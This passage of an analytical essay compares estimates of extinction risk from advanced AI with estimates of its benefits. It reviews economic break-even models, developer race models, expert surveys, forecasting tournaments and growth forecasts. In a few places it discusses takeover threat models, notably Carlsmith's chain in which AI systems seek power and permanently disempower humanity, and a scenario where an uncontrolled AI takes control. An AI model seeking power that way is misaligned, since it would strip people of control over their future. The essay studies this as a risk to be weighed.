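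The same reasoning explains why patience makes Growiec and Prettner's planner accept more risk at γ = 1, where the utility gap between fast and slow growth widens every year, and less risk at γ = 2, where the gap closes. They write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk, but their figures support this only when γ is 1 or below.

### Why γ matters less for longer lives

Raising γ from 2 to 3 cuts Jones's break-even risk by more than half if AI only increases wealth, but by less than a tenth if AI also halves mortality. This is because γ determines how quickly extra consumption within a year loses value, while lower mortality adds years of life.

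Cautious people may still have reason to reject a 29 percent risk. Jones's planner is averse to risk in consumption but neutral about risk in total welfare, so a half chance of two good lives is as attractive as one good life for certain. Most people are more careful than that with their own lives. Applying Bostrom's middle value for risk aversion, 0.26, to total welfare lowers Jones's 29 percent to about 22 percent, and a value of 0.5 lowers it to about 16 percent. Measuring the benefit in lives removes aversion to risk in consumption from the calculation, but not aversion to risk in total welfare, which Jones doesn't include.

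### What nearly all the models leave out

Most of the models have only two outcomes, success and death. If an AI instead took control and left people alive with half the welfare they would have had without it, Jones's break-even risk would be 45 percent rather than 29. If survivors' lives were as bad as ordinary lives are good, it would be 17 percent. Whether the break-even risk rises or falls therefore depends on how people would live under an AI they couldn't control, which nobody knows.

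Growiec and Prettner assume that a permanent loss of human power is as bad as everyone dying. They leave out accidents and deliberate misuse by people, and point out that the total risk must be greater than the one they study. Including these risks would favour more caution than their results suggest.

Unequal sharing of the gains probably affects the results too. The models that measure welfare give everyone the average gain, but much of the new wealth might go to the owners of AI companies, who would get the least welfare per dollar. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country, or people involved in a successful launch, might gain more than others, but he doesn't model it. Growiec and Prettner include a penalty for inequality in a welfare function, then set it aside. Under the most extreme penalty, only the worst-off person counts, and if AI did nothing for that person, no extinction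 risk would be acceptable.

The effect could reverse if the gains reached poor people first. At γ = 2, an American who consumes half the average would accept a 10 percent risk for the same growth that would justify a 4.9 percent risk for the average person. Medicine may also spread more evenly than wealth.

Competition between developers mostly affects the risk people end up taking, whatever risk would be acceptable. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of a race between two developers, each would suffer a loss D in a catastrophe. A planner acting for both would deploy the AI only if its value were above

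(I + 2(1 − π)D) / π,

where I is the cost of building it and π is the chance that deployment is safe. If I is 1, D is 10 and π is 90 percent, the AI must be worth at least 3.3. A developer who counted only its own loss would deploy at 2.2, and the fear of losing the race pushes it to go earlier still. Even this planner ignores the rest of humanity, whose losses would raise the bar much further.

The effect of particular policies is harder to predict. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a critical market size above which companies race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed. In their model, giving each company more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it raises the chance of doom after arrival on one side of the critical size and lowers it on the other. Binder adds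 that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques might encourage some of them to launch earlier.

Most of the models also assume that their own structure is right. In Jones's launch model with 10 percent growth, the break-even risk is 36 percent if γ is 1 and 4.9 percent if γ is 2. For a planner who thinks the two values are equally likely, averaging welfare across them, with an extra dollar today worth the same in each case, gives a break-even risk of 24 percent, which is closer to the higher figure. If wealth were infinite, even a 1 percent chance that γ is 1 would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

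Uncertainty about whose lives count can have an equally strong effect in the opposite direction. If a planner gives the total view a 1 percent weight and expects humanity to settle the galaxies, future lives will outweigh present ones in any decision about delay. Averaging across theories therefore tends to let the theory with the largest stakes determine the decision, and it isn't clear which theory that would be.

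Gan handles uncertainty about the productivity of safety research differently, by asking what a regulator could guarantee in the worst case. In Gan's scenario, the regulator wants to keep the monthly risk near 1 percent and delay AI by no more than a year. To do both, safety research must cut the final model's danger about 57-fold within 30 months. At the productivity that Gan infers from the AI Futures Project's judgments, this would take at least 17 months of all the company's computing power. If research were less than 57 percent as productive as that, no policy could meet both goals. Planning for the worst case favors caution, because the regulator would need evidence that safety research works before letting development continue on schedule.

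## Why benefit estimates are fewer and weaker than risk estimates

All the models above weigh a chance of disaster against a gain. Dozens of people have published a probability of disaster, but the gain is often promised without one, as with Amodei's doubled lifespan. Risk estimates are more careful than estimates of cures and longer lives, but not more careful than estimates of economic growth. The best-known risk figures are also less solid than they look.

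### What makes an estimate careful

An estimate is easier to trust if it concerns a defined event, preferably with a date, so that everyone can tell whether it happened. It also helps if its premises are explicit, so that critics can dispute one without rejecting the rest, and if several people reached it independently, using a method others can read and repeat. Trust also grows if someone has compared the estimate, or earlier forecasts by the same people, with what happened.

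### Estimates of extinction risk

The 5 percent median comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Those who answered the extinction question saw one of three versions. The broadest asked how likely it was that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another added a limit of 100 years, and a third asked only about cases where the outcome resulted from people's inability to control advanced AI. The median was 5 percent for the broadest version and 10 percent for the one about control. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause that outcome.

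Risk estimates also depend on who is asked. People at a public event at Harvard, who were asked a slightly differently worded question, gave a median of about 50 percent before the talks began (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers who work on existential risk gave a median of 25 percent for 2100. Large language models, asked the 2023 question word for word, gave an estimate of 10 percent (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The models probably learned from text that discusses these surveys, so their estimate is not an independent check.

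The survey's one real strength is that it has been repeated. It ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which the survey's lead researcher defends the method. But a large number of responses doesn't guarantee informed ones. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

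Forecasting tournaments use a stricter format. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent. Even with a clear event and good forecasters, the highest of these answers was almost 400,000 times the lowest.

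The most explicit premises come from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whose 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* split the danger into six steps. He gave a 65 percent chance that people could build sufficiently capable AI by 2070, an 80 percent chance that they would have strong incentives to do so, and a 40 percent chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still looked attractive. The remaining steps were that some systems would seek power in very damaging ways (65 percent), that this would permanently disempower humanity (40 percent), and that this would be an existential catastrophe (95 percent). Multiplying the six gives about 5 percent. Raising each of the first five by ten points gives 12 percent. Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10 percent.

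A chain like this also counts only one route to disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the total must include outcomes that don't pass through the catastrophe in the chain, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power. Leaving them out treats their probability as zero.

Public statements by AI researchers are much less precise. Klainerman (2026) compares some of them in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent covers the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent but gave no period in the statement Klainerman cites. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The three researchers could agree with one another, since their figures describe different events.

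Risk estimates tend to look firmer once somebody puts them in a model. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a median estimate of 5 percent for extinction, an older survey's 31 percent for bad or extremely bad outcomes, and a finding that between 38 and 51.4 percent of researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. From these it derives an "evidence-based estimate" of 15 percent, though none of them implies that number. The choice of estimate can greatly change a model's results. In Gan's model of three racing companies, a shared rule removes 69 percentage points of risk if racing carries a 75 percent risk, but only 21 points if the risk is 25 percent.

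In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10 percent, a forecast that can be checked after that date. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These thresholds are very different, because at $10 million per life, $100 billion corresponds to 10,000 deaths. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 percent.

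### Estimates of the benefits

Some benefits can be measured better than any extinction risk because they have already happened. *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025) cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which AI assistants made customer service workers 14 percent more productive on average, and novices up to 34 percent more. Researchers can repeat studies like this with new models and other jobs.

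Economists turn results from experiments on individual tasks into forecasts for the whole economy by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on those tasks and by labor's share of costs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies this formula to experiments with AI-assisted consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and estimates that productivity would be about 20 percent higher after ten years (19.9% × 175.1% × 57%).

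Other economists using the same approach estimate much smaller gains. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two well-known papers that reach very different conclusions from the same formula. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or less than 1 percent over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, or roughly 5 to 14 percent over a decade. The highest of the three estimates is almost 30 times the lowest. But readers can identify and dispute the input that causes the difference, which they can't do with a survey median.

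The most careful forecast of AI's economic benefits is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026). They wrote three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030 and asked people how likely each was and how it would affect growth. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

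The median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5 percent a year. Economists gave a 14 percent chance to the fastest scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent.

Those forecasts strongly affect how much risk is worth taking. Jones assumes that AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent, which gives a break-even risk of 4.9 percent when γ is 2. If AI raised growth from 2.5 to 3.5 percent, the same formula would give about 1.2 percent.

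Health estimates are much weaker. Valuations of a cancer cure or slower aging have clear premises and published methods, but they assume the treatment will be developed and don't estimate how likely that is. Estimates of lives saved depend on so many guesses that the cancer example above ranged from 500,000 to 320 million.

One early survey, cited in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), asked about both good and bad long-run effects of human-level AI. The median answers were 20 percent for an "extremely good" outcome and 5 percent for an extremely bad one, such as extinction. The same people used the same method for both estimates, but only the size of the bad outcome is obvious. If "extremely good" meant 40 more years of life for everyone, a person with 40 years left to live would gain 8 expected years and lose 2. If it meant five more years, the expected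 gain would fall to 1 year.

| Estimate | Defined event | Stated premises | Estimators | Published method | Checked against outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey of AI researchers | Partly | No | 2,778 | Yes | Only on other questions |
| Risk tournament | Yes, by 2100 | No | Many | Yes | Only on other questions |
| Carlsmith's six steps | Yes, by 2070 | Yes | One | Yes | No |
| Panel on 24 AI risks | Partly, by 2030 | No | 272 | Yes | Possible after 2030 |
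| US growth forecasts | Yes | Yes, three scenarios | 560 | Yes | Possible after 2030 |
| Productivity formula | Yes | Yes | Several teams | Yes | Possible in the 2030s |
| Workplace studies | Yes | Not needed | Several teams | Yes | Already measured |
| Valuations of cures | Yes | Yes | Few teams | Yes | No, they assume success |
| Company leaders' promises of cures | Rarely | Partly | Individuals | No | Possible in the 2030s |

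Benefit estimates are weakest for health, the benefit that Jones's model suggests could justify the most risk. Growth forecasts are at least as careful as the risk surveys.

### How accurate forecasters have been

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but forecasts of AI progress are easier to check. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

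Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. He expected AI to score 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but it reached 94 percent by September. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026.

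Forecasts of the economic effects were much more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Superforecasters predicted that AI companies' revenue would reach $90 billion a year by December 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July. But revenue measures what customers pay AI companies, which reflects only a small part of what happens to living standards or health.

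The risk surveys drew on a similar group of researchers, who apparently underestimated how fast AI would progress. Their estimates for the next decade or two are therefore probably too low, since dangerous systems may arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare. Their estimates of extinction risk within 100 years are less affected, because most of them already expected powerful AI by then. Faster progress could also bring cures sooner, but the record so far doesn't show whether hospitals and companies will adopt AI faster than forecasters expect.

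### Why the gap exists

The best-supported explanation is that benefits depend on institutions and adoption. A medicine has to get through trials, approval and delivery, and a business has to reorganize before AI makes it much more productive. An AI that tried to kill everyone wouldn't need people to buy or adopt anything.

Karger and colleagues found that most of their experts' disagreement about the long run remained even when everyone imagined the same AI, so it concerned the economic effects of AI more than how fast AI would improve. That casts doubt on the explanation in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) that growth forecasts differ largely because AI researchers expect AI to match human abilities and most economists don't.

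Moll and Imas (2026) also distinguish AI's abilities from economic growth in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They expect AI's abilities to keep exploding, but they think growth of 4 to 5 percent a year is a reasonable forecast for the next 10 to 15 years. Amodei has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year, and Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has told people to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s.

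However, risk depends on institutions too. Williams's 70 percent figure assumed that governments and companies would do nothing to slow AI down, and Carlsmith's chain includes people's decisions to build and deploy it. Uptake makes benefits harder to estimate, but it can't fully explain why benefit estimates are fewer and weaker.

Extinction is also simpler to describe. It is a single event that would take about 40 years of life, on average, from each person now alive, so a forecaster needs to supply only a probability. Benefits come in many forms, and each needs a probability, a size and a date. But extinction could also happen in many ways, and people still give one probability for all of them. Forecasters could similarly estimate a single total for benefits, such as life expectancy in 2050.

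Many experts may not have expected enough from AI to think its benefits worth estimating. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of the economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in a 2026 survey expected little to change by the end of 2030. This explains why economists have studied modest gains in such detail, but not why people who expect enormous gains haven't estimated them.

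AI companies may have little reason to publish precise estimates of AI's benefits, since they can attract investors and customers with a vivid promise and a precise figure gives critics something to check. But Anthropic has published some figures. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describes a modest scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and an extreme one in which growth reaches 15 percent a year. The extreme scenario also leaves nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed, which is unlikely to help Anthropic sell AI.

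Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers enter their own assumptions and see the resulting economy. Its three scenarios cover jobs and output but not cures for disease, and the company can publish all three without claiming that any of them will happen. Korinek told Axios, for *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the next year or two would show how quickly AI was improving and spreading.

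People who worry about extinction have a clearer motive to produce numbers, because a probability helps persuade governments and donors that the danger deserves attention. Their motive doesn't make the numbers wrong, and it hasn't stopped them from studying benefits. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded a lot of AI safety research, also paid for the growth forecasts by Karger and colleagues. On the other side, Barnett, who wants AI to go faster, has estimated the deaths caused by delay.

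Another possible reason is that safety rules generally ask whether a product is dangerous and leave customers to decide whether it is useful. The proposals for AI follow this pattern. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, but nobody would estimate the benefits to the public. Drug companies, however, have to prove that their medicines are both safe and effective. If regulators treated powerful AI like a drug, companies would need evidence for their claims about benefits.

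### Resistance from journals

Journals may also discourage research on both benefits and risks. Growiec has written that journals rejected *The Economics of p(doom)* seven times without sending it to reviewers. One of them, *Futures*, specializes in research about the future but rejected the paper as outside its scope. Reviewers at another journal objected that the paper's probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support.

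Growiec agreed that the extinction probabilities were subjective, since measuring them would require past cases in which humanity lost control of a superhuman AI and died out. He added that the paper's main argument didn't depend on any particular probability. He thinks journals prefer studies of existing data, which go out of date almost immediately when the subject is AI, and that editors may find extinction frightening or see little to gain from publishing on it.

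In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Andrew Leigh suggests one reason for the difference. Economists' usual tools suit small changes, known probabilities and disasters from which people recover, and extinction fits none of these.

Growiec's account concerns only one paper, and he is one of its frustrated authors. The paper eventually appeared in *Economic Modelling*, and Growiec and Prettner thank two reviewers for their help. Jones had already published his model in a leading journal. Resistance to papers about extinction also can't explain why risk estimates outnumber benefit estimates, because it should make risk estimates scarcer. This resistance may help explain why so much work on both appears in blog posts and working papers, which don't require peer review.

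### What a careful benefit estimate would contain

A careful estimate of the benefits would start with an outcome that statisticians already record, such as life expectancy at age 40, and say how it would change without the AI. The benefits would have to come from the same kind of AI as the risk, so the estimate would leave out gains that narrow tools could deliver.

The forecasters would then split the benefit into steps, as Carlsmith did with the risk. Suppose AI that can do a biologist's whole job arrives by 2035. The table shows two invented sets of probabilities for an extra ten years of life.

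| Step | Doubtful forecaster | Confident forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds treatments that add ten years | 50% | 90% |
| They pass trials and win approval by 2050 | 60% | 90% |
| They reach nearly everyone | 60% | 90% |
| Safer tools wouldn't have found them anyway | 50% | 90% |
| All four steps | 9% | 66% |
| Expected gain per person | 0.9 years | 6.6 years |
| Break-even risk | 2.2% | 14% |

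If the ten years were certain, the break-even risk would be 20 percent. The confident forecaster's figure is well below that, and the doubtful forecaster's is about 2 percent. Both figures leave out people who die before 2050 and every benefit except these ten years. Splitting a forecast into steps can also make the overall probability too low, because people rarely say that any single step is 99 percent likely.

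The forecasters should include doctors, trial statisticians and regulators as well as AI researchers, and they should publish their reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts of US life expectancy in 2100 already draw on many forecasters and defined scenarios, but they would be more useful for this purpose if they separated gains to people now alive from gains to people born later.

Conditional forecasts are hard to score because only one version of the future happens. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Forecasters can still build a record on intermediate steps, such as how many AI-designed drugs succeed in phase 2 trials or how long it takes to recruit patients. Someone who predicted a 70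 percent phase 2 success rate for 2032 and saw 40 percent should then expect less from AI medicine in 2050.
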